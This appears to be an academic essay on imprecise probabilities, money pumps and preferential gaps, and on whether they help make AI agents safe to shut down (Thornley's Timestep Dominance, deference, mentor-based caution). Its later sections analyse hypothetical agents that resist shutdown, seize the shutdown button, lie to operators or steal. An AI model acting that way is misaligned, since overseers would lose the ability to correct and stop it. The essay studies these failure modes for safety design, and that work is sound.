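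Thornley agrees with Wentworth that resolute agents act as if they had completed their preferences when they face money pumps, but this need not make all their preferences complete. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley denies that any theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. In the discussion of that post, Thornley considers an agent that never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Its preferences become complete in practice only when, for every pair of options with a gap between them, it has turned down something better than one of the two. An agent that gives up Sure for Gamble has closed the gap between Gamble and Stay, but not the gap between Gamble and Sure. Thornley thinks closing every gap might take a very long time or never happen.

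Petersen's reply about repeated menus doesn't work for the composite agent in premise 1, which has a deterministic tie-breaker. If that agent once picks Gamble from a menu of Sure, Gamble and Stay, it will pick Gamble from that menu every time, and an observer who treats this as a preference will predict its choice correctly.

Changing the menu is a better test. An agent that breaks ties by giving H a probability of 0.45 values Gamble at 1.25. It picks Gamble over Sure but switches to Sure if Sure pays 1.5, just as an agent with complete preferences would. Wentworth is right about this agent, but only because its tie-breaker has already completed its preferences, not because of planning.

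The agent with the least-intervention ranking, by contrast, picks Gamble over Sure even if Sure pays 9, and picks Stay over Gamble even if Gamble pays 5 more than before. It also keeps Gamble and refuses Stay if it has turned down Sure, but picks Stay over Gamble if Sure was never available. Its plan in one series therefore doesn't reveal complete preferences that would predict its choices in another.

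The objector can respond by treating the agent's whole life as a single series. The complete class theorem then supports Wentworth because, under the conditions given earlier, any plan that Dynamic Strong Maximality permits at the start is best under some member of the credal set. But which member depends on the plans available, and a different series of offers could lead the same agent to a plan that is best under another member. Premise 2 is therefore true of each series taken separately, which is not enough for the objector if safety depends on what the agent would do across many possible series.

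Wentworth and Petersen came close to agreeing on what would settle their dispute. Wentworth observed that an agent that is safe to switch off should refuse to spend resources to cause or prevent a shutdown, but should still spend them to get better outcomes within each case. If it did this consistently across enough outcomes, its behaviour would reveal a preferential gap, which no standard expected-utility maximizer has. Wentworth wanted to know whether capable agents that follow Petersen's rule would keep such gaps. Petersen thought the results were grounds for optimism, but had not yet worked out how the rule would combine with Thornley's other conditions for shutdown.

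### Choosing to become complete

Wentworth and Lorell also argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences would want to get rid of them. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a swap for a different one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If those are the only swaps on offer, they keep the mushroom pizza, although both would rather have pepperoni.

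They could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. That might be a bad deal for one of them if one kind of swap is more common than the other, so Wentworth and Lorell randomize whether each veto lapses. With the right probabilities, the pair get anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which both prefer.

According to Wentworth and Lorell, a contract of this kind is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. They conclude that such an agent has an incentive to complete its preferences, at random if necessary, and that its preferences are stable only once it becomes a utility maximizer.

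Sure, Stay and Gamble satisfy this condition. Suppose a fair coin toss gives the agent either Stay or Gamble. If it gets Stay, it can swap it for Gamble, and if it gets Gamble, it can swap it for Sure. Let g be the expected value of Gamble, which is 25p − 10 if H has probability p. Before the toss, the agent has four possible policies:

| Policy | Expected value | Best when the probability of H is |
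|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 0.5g | never |
| Swap Stay for Gamble, but keep Gamble | g | 0.44 or more |
| Make both swaps | 0.5g + 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.44 |
| Keep Stay, but swap Gamble for Sure | 0.5 | 0.4 or less |

If an agent with a status-quo tie-breaker judges each swap separately, it refuses both, which is worse than making both by 0.5 under every member of the credal set. Each of the other three policies is best under some probability in the interval, so an agent that avoids the dominated policy acts like a precise Bayesian whichever of them it picks. The agent doesn't have to change its preferences to avoid refusing both swaps, since Dynamic Strong Maximality already rules that out if the agent plans before the toss.

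The result is different if the agent starts planning only after the toss. If it has Stay, it can keep it or swap it for Gamble, and if it has Gamble, it can keep it or swap it for Sure. In either case it can refuse the swap without choosing a dominated option. So an agent that plans only from its present position can keep its gaps, while one that follows the plan it would have made before the toss has to act as if it had none. Petersen notes that AI alignment researchers often discuss a version of resolute choice under the name "updatelessness".

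Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a tension in their argument, which treats agents as myopic when they trade but farsighted when they sign contracts. Thornley replied that an agent that can foresee the trades can choose a good sequence without completing its preferences, while an agent that can't foresee them has no reason to want a contract. But Wentworth and Lorell point out that the farsighted part need not be the agent, since a designer, evolution or a training process could shape the agent's preferences in advance. A training process that rewarded average results over many coin tosses would favour making both swaps over refusing both, even if the agent never planned before a toss.

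They also mention that a contract may be impossible if John and David disagree about which offers are coming, although bets between them might help. The members of a credal set normally differ too. In the coin-toss example, they differ only about H, so making both swaps is better than refusing both according to every member. If they also differed about how likely each offer was, there might be no change to the agent's policy that was better according to every member, and the gaps would be easier to keep.

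## What it means to act as if one had a prior

Premise 2 is only the claim that some precise Bayesian picks the same acts as the composite agent. If the objector may use any prior and any utility function, there is always such a Bayesian, and we learn nothing about the agent from the fact that one exists. The premise is informative only if something restricts which priors and utility functions the objector may use. Even then, a prior that fits the agent's choices may not represent what the agent believes.

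### A utility function for every policy

A *policy* specifies what an agent does after every possible *history*, which includes everything the agent has seen and done and the menu it now faces. For any policy, we can set the utility of an act after a given history to 1 if the policy specifies that act and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that follows the policy then gets 1 at every step, which is the most any act can give, so it maximizes expected utility whatever its prior.

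The agent that cycles through Stay, Gamble and Sure passes this test easily, because we can give it a utility function that assigns 1 to every choice in the cycle. The agent still pays money to go round the cycle, but this utility function doesn't depend on money. A thermostat and a robot that only twitches also pass.

The construction needs a small change if utility adds up over time. A robot that gets a utility of 1 for every twitch might do better to stop twitching and repair itself, so that it can twitch for longer. We can avoid this by giving a utility of 1 to complete histories in which every act follows the policy, and 0 to all others.

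A utility function of this kind doesn't predict choices from new menus. Suppose an observer sees the agent decline bet B, and the prize then drops from $15 to $12. A precise Bayesian who cares only about money must decline again, because the new bet is worse than the one she declined. The constructed utility function allows either choice, and the observer can't assign its values for the new menu without already knowing what the agent will choose from it.

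*Rational preference* (1996) argues that decision theory has no agreed interpretation and that "utility" has no single clear meaning. If utility merely describes choices that satisfy the axioms, the advice to maximize it is empty, because anyone who satisfies the axioms is already maximizing it and anyone who violates them has no such function to maximize.

### A prior for every policy

Requiring utility to depend only on money doesn't solve the problem if the prior is unrestricted. In the earlier urn example, an agent could plan to guess urn 1 only after seeing a red ball, although red balls are four times as common in urn 2. The expected loss of this plan is 9 if the ball came from urn 1 and 2.4 if it came from urn 2. Guessing urn 1 only after seeing a green ball has a lower expected loss in both cases, so the first plan isn't optimal under any prior over the two urns.

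Suppose each state specifies the ball's colour as well as its urn, and the objector may give these six states any probabilities. If the chosen prior has red balls coming only from urn 1 and all other balls only from urn 2, the plan never makes a mistake under that prior. The complete class theorem therefore gives us very little information when the states are this detailed and the prior may contradict the known contents of the urns.

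*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a more general result about AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that gives some probability to every environment in a very large class. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow the policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a chosen threshold, say 0.1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

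The construction adds one hypothesis to an ordinary prior of the kind AIXI uses: the world behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent deviates. With a threshold of 0.1, the hypothesis gets a weight of 10/11 and the ordinary prior gets 1/11. Both make the same predictions while the agent obeys, so no observation changes these weights. Deviating is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, while obeying is worth more than the 0.1 threshold. The agent therefore obeys and never discovers that deviating would not end its rewards.

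If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy is optimal throughout that lifetime under some dogmatic prior. This prior gives every environment in the class positive probability, so requiring an open-minded prior would not exclude it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail to learn to act optimally.

Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for agents with a finite lifetime. Under this prior, the agent's acts have no effect on the rewards it expects, so every policy is optimal and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. A Bayesian with this precise prior can match any composite agent, but only by using a tie-breaker for every choice. An objector who relied on this match to argue that imprecision is idle would have to accept that the precise prior is idle too.

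### Restrictions that give the premise content

The dogmatic prior can fit any policy because it allows doubts about what acts lead to. In the cycle of Stay, Gamble and Sure, no prior fitted the agent's choices because Sure paid 1 more than Stay whether or not H was true. A Bayesian who feared punishment for choosing Sure could still prefer Stay. To give premise 2 content, the objector has to accept restrictions such as these:

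- The same prior applies to every menu. Otherwise a Bayesian could decline bet A because H is 80% likely and bet B because H is 10% likely.
- Utility depends only on outcomes, such as final wealth. It does not depend on which act or history led to them.
- The utility of an outcome doesn't change with the menu or the state. If it can change with the menu, a Bayesian can match the cycle, and if it can change with the state, many different priors fit the same bets.
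- The prior respects what the agent knows about its acts, including the payoffs on a ticket and the contents of an urn.

Under these restrictions, premise 2 is true of an agent that breaks ties with a fixed member of its credal set, but false of the agents whose choices fit no single prior.

The objector might try to avoid the restriction on menus by describing outcomes in more detail. In John Broome's example, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying home, and staying home to Rome. The cycle disappears if staying home after an offer of Rome is a different outcome from staying home after an offer of mountaineering, because Maurice can rank the first above both trips and the second below both. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović discusses Broome's warning that this strategy can make the requirements of rationality vacuous.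 If every change of menu creates new outcomes, nobody's preferences can form a cycle.

A sensible limit is to distinguish two outcomes only if the agent has a reason to care about the difference. Maurice may have such a reason if he thinks staying home is cowardly when he could be climbing. An agent that cares only about money has no reason to treat a payoff of 0 differently because Gamble was also available.

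No theorem establishes whether an agent's utility depends only on outcomes, because that is a fact about the agent. In debates about AI, people who expect capable systems to have such utilities often argue that training that rewards results will tend to remove habits that waste resources by going in circles. This argument is reasonable, but it supports premise 2 only for agents trained this way, and a designer may want an agent that also cares about how it acts.

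### Is the matching prior a belief?

Clifton and DiGiovanni deny that a prior must represent what the agent believes, even when it satisfies all the restrictions. In their view, arguments from sure loss show at most that an agent should choose as if it had some prior, not that it should write one down and calculate with it. The prior that fits its choices afterwards may have nothing to do with the beliefs it consciously endorses.

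Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, make the same distinction. They note that a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. They also imagine a blow to the head that gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his dispositions to act unchanged. Holmes is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler and wants her to be in danger, yet he still acts to keep her safe. A representation theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, also observes that these theorems don't show that the probabilities they construct are a person's degrees of belief.

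The agent that breaks ties with a prior of 0.95 is a less fanciful example. It bets on H as if the probability were 0.8, but only because 0.8 is the upper limit of its credal set, and nothing in the agent singles out 0.8 as the probability of H.

Meacham and Weisberg pose a dilemma for anyone who wants to infer beliefs from choices. If the link between the two is an empirical claim, psychology counts against it. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off their desk. If the link is true by definition, it is uninteresting, because it no longer concerns belief in the ordinary sense.

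The objector faces a similar choice about how to read the claim that the composite agent really believes H to degree 0.45. The claim may be about how the agent works, which a designer could check by looking at its program. Or it may just be another way of describing the agent's choices, in which case it can't show that the credal set plays no part in producing them.

### A bet at 0.5

A commenter on Clifton and DiGiovanni's post thought that the matching prior should at least lie within the agent's credal set. DiGiovanni saw no reason for this requirement if the prior is only a mathematical device for describing behaviour. The commenter then tried to derive it from betting:

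1. An agent should give some probability to being asked to bet on any question.
2. To avoid a dominated plan, it has to commit itself in advance to the odds it would offer.
3. If it matches a Bayesian with prior P, it must offer P's odds, since that Bayesian would expect to do worse with any others.
4. It may offer only odds that its credal set contains, so P must be in the set.

DiGiovanni replied that step 4 assumes a convex set. Suppose an agent's credal set gives a proposition X every probability from 0.2 to 0.49 and from 0.51 to 0.7, but none in between. DiGiovanni thought this agent may still bet at 0.5. On this view, the matching prior need only lie in the *convex hull* of the credal set, the smallest convex set that contains it. Here the hull is the interval from 0.2 to 0.7.

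Whether the agent may bet at 0.5 depends on its permissibility rule. Suppose it must state a forecast x for X, with the same squared penalty as in the earlier forecast for H. If X has probability p, the expected loss exceeds the minimum by (x − p)². Forecasts below 0.5 do worse than 0.5 if p is 0.7, and forecasts above 0.5 do worse if p is 0.2. So no forecast beats 0.5 under every member of the set, and maximality permits it. E-admissibility forbids it, because 0.5 is the best forecast only if p is exactly 0.5, and no member of the set gives X that probability.

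*Finite approximations to coherent choice* (2012) explains why the gap makes no difference under maximality. The rule depends only on the extreme points of the set's closed convex hull, which for bets on X are 0.2 and 0.7. By contrast, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* that any gap can affect which options are permissible under a rule like E-admissibility. For each probability function, they construct a menu on which every option is permissible if and only if the function belongs to the set. For a probability of 0.5, the menu contains a ticket that pays 1 if X is true, a ticket that pays 1 if X is false, and a sure 0.5. The sure payment is best only at 0.5, so this agent may not take it.

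DiGiovanni's reply therefore works for agents that use Dynamic Strong Maximality, the rule he and Clifton suggest, but fails for agents that use E-admissibility. Levi avoids the problem by requiring credal sets to be convex.

DiGiovanni knew of no general argument for that requirement, and *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues against it, partly because it excludes natural constraints on belief, such as independence. In an example of Richard Jeffrey's in *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, two events are independent under each of two probability functions. The first function gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the second gives each 2/3. If we average the two functions, each event has a probability of 1/2, but the events are no longer independent, because the probability that both occur is 5/18 rather than 1/4.

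The difference can affect what an agent may do. Let the events be rain in Lima and a fault in a machine. Suppose the agent can buy a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if the machine is faulty. Under the average, news of rain raises the probability of a fault from 1/2 to 5/9. Paying $1 to learn whether it rained, and buying the ticket only if it did, is then worth about $1.78, while always buying and never buying are both worth 0. But the news is irrelevant to the fault under both original functions. If the credal set contains only those two, paying for the news is impermissible under E-admissibility but permissible under maximality. So a prior from the convex hull can make one event relevant to another even when it is irrelevant under every member of the credal set.

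DiGiovanni considers a similar case, in which someone funds work on shrimp welfare for its near-term benefits. But every view this person finds reasonable implies that the work's long-term effects are either very good or very bad. Their choice would be optimal under a prior on which the long-term effects almost cancel. This prior is an average of the views they find reasonable, but they need not find the average itself reasonable.

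The interval from 0.1 to 0.8 is convex, so no such gap arises for H. But even a matching prior inside the credal set need not be the agent's belief. The set also contains members that give H other probabilities, and the agent's evidence doesn't favor any of them.

### Beliefs as dispositions to choose

Some theorists deny that an agent's beliefs can differ from those its choices suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the statistician Bruno de Finetti understood belief as what determines a person's dispositions to choose among bets. In his test, a person states the rate at which they would exchange a sum that depends on some event for a guaranteed payment, before they know which side of the exchange they will be on. On this view, an agent that always states 0.45 for H believes H to degree 0.45.

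*The Dispositional Account of Credence* adapts de Finetti's idea to imprecise beliefs. In its example, a person's probability that a neighbour has a tin of sardines in her cupboard ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. When taking the test, the person might say 0.356, but could easily have said 0.357 with the same evidence and preferences. The paper defines a person's beliefs by all the answers they would give in such nearby scenarios, and this person's beliefs are imprecise because those answers vary.

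This account seems to favor the objector. An agent with a deterministic tie-breaker always gives the same answer, so by this test the tie-breaker has made its belief precise.

But de Finetti's test can assign the same belief to two agents who choose differently. Suppose the worst-case agent takes the test for H and guards against being given either side of the exchange. If it states a rate of x per dollar, its worst expected loss is the larger of 0.8 − x and x − 0.1. This is smallest at x = 0.45, which is also the midpoint agent's answer. Yet when the worst-case agent is free to decline, it has different prices for buying and issuing a ticket on H, while the midpoint agent has one price for both.

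*The Dispositional Account of Credence* accepts that a fuller account would include other choices, such as whether someone walks or runs to catch a train. Such an account should also fit with functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its role in a network of inputs, behaviour and other states. Once ordinary purchases and sales count, the worst-case agent's dispositions no longer fit 0.45 or any other single probability. The dispositional view therefore helps the objector only if one prior fits all the relevant choices, which premise 2 has to establish.

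### "As if" as advice

A 2026 essay replying to DiGiovanni advises people who want to help everyone impartially to act as if they had precise probabilities and precise expected utilities. They may state a probability, or just assume they could find one if they thought for long enough. They may also rely on rules of thumb, as long as these serve the aim of maximizing expected value.

The essay argues that people can have good reasons they can't yet articulate, much as mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true before anyone can prove it. It also notes that forecasters give useful probabilities for political events without a complete list of what might happen. It accepts ranges as descriptions of how a person's opinion might change, but rejects the idea that beliefs are fundamentally imprecise.

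The essay's dispute with DiGiovanni is partly about small pieces of evidence. Suppose an open letter in favor of a pause in AI development grows from nearly 34,000 signatures to 40,000. DiGiovanni thinks that someone who had no idea whether a pause would help should still have no idea, while the essay holds that they have learned something if the number grew faster than they expected.

In the essay's own example, Alice has two hidden piles of objects and shows us a pebble from the left one. The essay takes this as slight evidence that the left pile is heavier, since an object drawn at random is more likely to come from the heavier pile. A critic replied that the evidence from the pebble outweighs the little we knew before. The critic thought a fairer test would start with substantial conflicting evidence and add something trivial, such as a breeze that blows a little dust from one pile to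 the other.

If the essay is right, a designer has a reason to build a precise Bayesian. But advice to act as if one had a precise prior would be pointless if every agent already did so. An agent doesn't act that way if no single prior fits its choices.

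## Whether the safety comes from the tie-breaker alone

According to the objection, a credal set adds nothing, and any safety benefit comes from the tie-breaker. We can test this by varying one part of the composite agent at a time and checking whether its choices change. Suppose the agent can accept or decline bet B, which gains 15 if H is true and loses 10 if it is false. Accepting represents a risky act, and declining represents leaving the matter to a human.

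### Four agents and two bets

Two agents give H a probability of exactly 0.45, and two give it the interval from 0.1 to 0.8. In each pair, one agent has a cautious tie-breaker, which declines whenever declining is permissible, and the other has a reckless tie-breaker, which accepts whenever accepting is permissible. All four use maximality. The table also includes an even bet, which gains 10 if H is true and loses 10 if it is false.

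| Agent | Bet B | Even bet |
|---|---|---|
| Precise, cautious | accepts | declines |
| Precise, reckless | accepts | declines |
| Imprecise, cautious | declines | declines |
| Imprecise, reckless | accepts | accepts |

Bet B has an expected value of 1.25 at a credence of 0.45, so the precise agents must accept it and never consult their tie-breakers. The imprecise agents are permitted to accept or decline, so their tie-breakers determine which they do.

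Suppose a designer starts with the precise, reckless agent and wants it to decline bet B. Making its tie-breaker cautious has no effect by itself, and neither does giving it the credal set. The agent declines only after both changes, so whichever change comes second seems to be the whole cause. Crediting the tie-breaker alone assumes that the agent already had the credal set.

The even bet shows that a credal set can also make an agent less safe. The bet is worth −1 at 0.45, so both precise agents decline it. The imprecise, reckless agent accepts because the bet is worth 6 at 0.8. The credal set determines when the agent uses its tie-breaker to decide what to do, so a wide set with a bad tie-breaker is worse than no set.

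The set also limits the agent's choices under either tie-breaker. Even the reckless agent declines a bet that gains 1 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise, because its expected value is at most −1.2. If the gain is raised to 100, even the cautious agent accepts, because the expected value is then at least 1.

### Charging a precise agent for acting

The objector's best reply is to build caution into the precise agent's utility function by subtracting a penalty whenever the agent accepts a bet. If the penalty is the right size, an agent that gives H a probability of 0.45 will decline every bet that the imprecise, cautious agent declines.

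To find that cost, take a bet that pays x if H is true and y if it is false. The precise agent values it at 0.45x + 0.55y. The imprecise, cautious agent accepts only if the bet is better than declining under every member of its set, so what matters is the bet's lowest expected value:

- If x is greater than y, the lowest value is at p = 0.1, where the bet is worth 0.1x + 0.9y. This is 0.35(x − y) less than the precise agent's value.
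- If y is greater than x, the lowest value is at p = 0.8, where the bet is worth 0.8x + 0.2y. This is 0.35(y − x) less.

The cost must therefore be 0.35 times the absolute difference between x and y. For bet B this is 0.35 × 25 = 8.75, which lowers the bet's value from 1.25 to −7.5. A smaller cost could also make the agent decline bet B, but the agent would then accept too soon as the payoffs improved.

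At ten times the stakes, the cost rises to 87.5. No constant cost can make the precise agent choose as the imprecise agent does. The cost would have to be at least 1.25 to stop the precise agent from accepting bet B, and at least 12.5 at ten times the stakes. But a cost of 1.25 would also make the precise agent refuse a free ticket that pays $2 if H is true, since the precise agent values it at only 90 cents. The imprecise agent accepts that ticket.

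The formula also shows how much of the credal set the objector has kept. The 0.35 is half the width of the interval from 0.1 to 0.8. It would be 0.05 for an interval from 0.4 to 0.5, and zero for a fair coin. A designer who wants the right cost for every bet therefore needs to know how imprecise the evidence is about each proposition, which the credal set records.

The cost also depends on a loss that didn't happen, so it isn't an ordinary cost attached to an outcome. An agent that wins 15 on bet B pays 8.75, but it would have paid 5.6 for the same winnings if the possible loss had been only 1. A utility function over whole histories could include such a cost, but it could also include almost anything else.

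A single pessimistic prior doesn't work either. An agent that gives H a probability of 0.3 values bet B at −2.5 and declines it, but it values the mirror-image bet A at 7.5 and accepts. The imprecise, cautious agent declines both. Lowering the probability of H raises the probability of its negation, so a pessimistic prior is a good substitute only if the designer knows whether the danger comes from betting on H or against it. The Bayesian who weights losses six times as heavily as gains matches the imprecise agent on bets for and against H, but she also refuses favorable bets on fair coins.

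The objector's design may still be good enough for a narrow job. If every bet offered had the payoffs of bet A or bet B, a constant cost of 8.75 would give the right answer each time, and the designer wouldn't need the set.

### Caution and deference with one prior

A precise agent can also be safe without copying the imprecise agent's choices. The robot in Benavoli and colleagues' argument has a single probability distribution over the human's possible utility functions, which it learns from her choices. It acts, does nothing or defers to her, whichever has the highest expected payoff for her. The robot is therefore a precise Bayesian, and the incomplete preferences are the human's.

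Bet B shows how such a robot comes to defer. Let H now be the proposition that the human would welcome some act. The act is worth 15 to her if H is true and −10 if it is false. If H has a probability of 0.45, acting is worth 1.25 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, deferring is worth 0.45 × 15 = 6.75, because she allows the act only when she wants it. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 6.75 − 12.25e. The robot defers as long as e is below about 0.45.

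A robot that is certain the human would welcome the act values acting at 15 and deferring at 15(1 − e), so it has no reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. To stay under a fallible human's supervision, the robot must therefore represent its uncertainty about whether the human would welcome the act. A single probability function can do that, so the objector is right that deference doesn't require a credal set.

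The human's preferential gaps matter because the robot may mistake them for errors. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a human choosing between options she can't compare will look irrational to the robot, since she may choose differently when she sees the same pair again. If she chooses by tossing a coin and the robot concludes that she gets half of all decisions wrong, deferring is worth only 0.625, so the robot acts without asking her.

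Their remedy is to let the human say that she can't choose, and to have the robot learn more than one utility function for her. In one example, an option scores 9.47 on one utility function and 3.05 on another, while a second option scores 9.1 and 8.88. Neither is better on both, so the robot learns that she can't compare them. The rules they use to model her choices include counterparts of maximality and E-admissibility, with several utility functions instead of several probability functions. Imprecision is useful here for describing the person the robot serves, whether or not the robot's own beliefs are imprecise.

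For shutdown itself, they recommend a *lexicographic* utility function, under which obeying a shutdown instruction takes priority over any amount of success at other tasks. The ordinary task is used only to choose among the acts that meet this safety requirement, so the tie-breaker makes the robot useful but doesn't make it stop.

Ebtekar and Cohen make an agent cautious using a single prior, an approach they contrast with maximin over several priors. Actual rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward as low as −L, where L is large. Suppose L is 100 and the agent usually gets 0.8. If the agent believes a new scheme has a 99% chance of yielding 1 and a 1% chance of yielding −100, the scheme's expected reward is −0.01, so the agent rejects it. After long experience of good rewards, the agent considers familiar situations safe but still sees a risk of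 disaster in unfamiliar ones.

This does better than a constant penalty for acting, because the agent's caution depends on how novel the situation is. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the reward-maximizing part of the agent never brings about a simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. They also prove that the agent's performance catches up with that of its best mentor at almost all times, although it consults mentors less and less often. A safe agent therefore doesn't need a credal set, but its safety still depends on two components. The prior and the possible loss determine when the agent's predicted value falls to −1 and it must yield control. The mentor determines what happens next, so the theorem gives no protection if the mentor is unsafe.

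### Thornley's proposal for shutdown

The best-developed proposal to use preferential gaps for AI safety doesn't rely on a credal set either. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. Such an agent might prefer making $3 to making $1 before the same early shutdown, but it has no preference between either of these and any trajectory that ends later. The gaps come from what the agent values, and improving either trajectory doesn't remove them.

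An agent that lacks a preference chooses at random on this proposal, which might suggest that it would resist shutdown half the time. An earlier post by Thornley, *The Shutdown Problem*, explains why it should not, using a choice between leaving the shutdown button alone and blocking it. Blocking costs 1 unit of utility at the start but makes an early shutdown much less likely:

| | Leave | Block |
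|---|---|---|
| Probability of early shutdown | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total utility if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Total utility if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected total utility | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected total utility blocks the button. Thornley instead wants the agent to follow *Timestep Dominance*, which the later paper renames Neutrality. This principle requires the agent to prefer one option to another if the first has at least as high an expected utility given shutdown at each possible time, and a higher one given shutdown at at least one of those times. Leave is better by 1 whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent strictly prefers to leave the button alone and doesn't need a tie-breaker.

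This reasoning would be a mistake for most agents. Thornley discusses an example of Joyce's in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. You would rather keep the $10 whether or not your windshield ends up smashed, but you should pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely and you would rather lose $10 than have your windshield smashed. Thornley's agent has no corresponding preference for a late shutdown over an early one, so it has nothing to gain by paying to make a late shutdown more likely.

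The gaps are also meant to make Timestep Dominance easier to train. Suppose an agent fetching coffee chooses at random between two identical cups. If a barista is about to hand over one of them at random, bribing the barista to favor the cup on the right would waste the user's money. Training for competence should remove such bribes, and *The Shutdown Problem* suggests that the agent will learn a general lesson not to spend resources shifting probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. If it has also learned to choose at random between early and late shutdowns, the lesson should apply to shutdown too.

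A gap that comes from a credal set doesn't guarantee this result. Suppose that being switched off is worth 0 to an agent and continuing to run is worth as much as bet B. The agent has a 10% chance of continuing if it leaves the button alone, and it can pay 0.5 to raise that chance to 90%. Paying changes its expected utility by between −6.5 and 7.5, depending on the member of the set, so maximality permits it to pay. It may do so if its tie-breaker is random, but a cautious tie-breaker prevents this. For a precise agent with a credence of 0.45, paying is worth 0.5 more than not paying, so it pays whatever its tie-breaker. As with the four agents, the good result requires both the set and a suitable tie-breaker. And if running were worth 9 more than bet B, paying would be better by at least 0.7 under every member, so the agent would pay even with a cautious tie-breaker.

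### Where Thornley's agents need a tie-breaker

Timestep Dominance leaves some choices open. Suppose an agent can make $1 now, or invest and make $3 later if it is still running. Taking the $1 is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late. Thornley adds conditions under which the agent gives each possible shutdown time a fixed weight and maximizes the weighted total. With equal weights, taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Thornley calls this stronger condition Neutrality+.

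The fixed weights work much like a tie-breaker that follows one member of a credal set. Leave is worth 1 more than Block under any weights that add up to 1, just as one act can be better than another under every member of a set. The choice about investing, however, depends on the particular weights. In such cases, the objector is wrong to credit the tie-breaker with the safety. The agent leaves the button alone because Leave is better than Block for every shutdown time, and the tie-breaker serves to make the agent useful.

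Thornley acknowledges that an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ will have complete preferences over the options it faces in deployment. Gaps in its preferences still have a "vital but indirect role", because they shape what the agent learns in training. The agent then behaves like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. So the objector can point to a Bayesian that behaves the same way, but that Bayesian is wrong about what its own acts can affect.

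That difference may matter to a designer. Thornley points out that it might be hard to give an agent such a belief, and that the agent might later discover its mistake. The agent might also revise its other beliefs to protect this one, for instance by inventing new laws of physics under which shutdown is impossible. An agent that doesn't care about the timing of shutdown can have accurate beliefs.

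In some cases, the weights affect whether the agent resists. Suppose the agent would make 10 paperclips after successfully resisting shutdown, because success would show that it was powerful, but only 2 further paperclips if it allowed shutdown and survived. Allowing shutdown is better if shutdown comes early, and resisting is better if it comes late. With equal weights, allowing scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent resists.

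Thornley expects such cases to do little harm, because surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore prefer a feeble attempt, which might raise its chance of survival only from 0.1 to 0.1001. This reply depends on the agent drawing that inference. A critic of the original proposal raised a more practical worry, that an agent may be able to resist without giving anything up. Timestep Dominance doesn't rule out such resistance. For example, the agent might have spare computing time in which to seize the button, or find that lying to its operators takes less effort than gathering accurate data for them.

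Agents that satisfy Timestep Dominance can be reckless in other ways. In one example, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will make another $100 if it isn't shut down first. Its chance of making the $100 is 99% if it works honestly and 1% if it steals, so the expected totals are $100 and $3. But the agent steals, because stealing brings in a dollar more no matter when shutdown comes. *The Shutdown Problem* argues that this follows from the design, because an agent that worked honestly just to avoid shutdown would, by the same reasoning, give up a dollar to disable the shutdown button. Thornley proposes shutting the agent down and retraining it to care about not stealing.

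### The gap in the behavior itself

A short proof supports Wentworth's remark that the desired behavior would itself reveal a preferential gap. Suppose an agent would pay a little to be shut down with $3 instead of $1, but wouldn't pay anything to switch, in either direction, between running with $2 and being shut down with either sum. If its preferences were complete, it would have to be indifferent between running with $2 and each of the shutdown outcomes. It would then also be indifferent between being shut down with $1 and with $3, which contradicts its willingness to pay for the $3.

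So no precise Bayesian with accurate beliefs and a utility function over these outcomes behaves like this. This is the strongest reason to deny that imprecision is idle in an AI system, although here the agent's values are imprecise rather than its probabilities.

Wentworth also distinguished the preferences a designer puts into an agent from the preferences its choices reveal. A tie-breaker that follows a fixed member of the credal set hides gaps in the agent's preferences from observers, and trammelling may close some of them. A designer therefore can't establish that an agent is safe to switch off just by pointing to gaps in its program. Thornley thinks trammelling wouldn't change the choice between Leave and Block, because it turns gaps into preferences but doesn't reverse existing preferences.

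### Training for gaps

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents to have such gaps. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds, where they could press a button to delay shutdown. Each agent went through the same world 32 times with no memory of earlier attempts, and got less reward for repeating an attempt length it had already chosen. With two possible lengths and the settings they used for a language model, repeating the first length on the second attempt multiplies the reward by about 0.89, while switching multiplies it by about 1.12. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting the most valuable coins available in that time.

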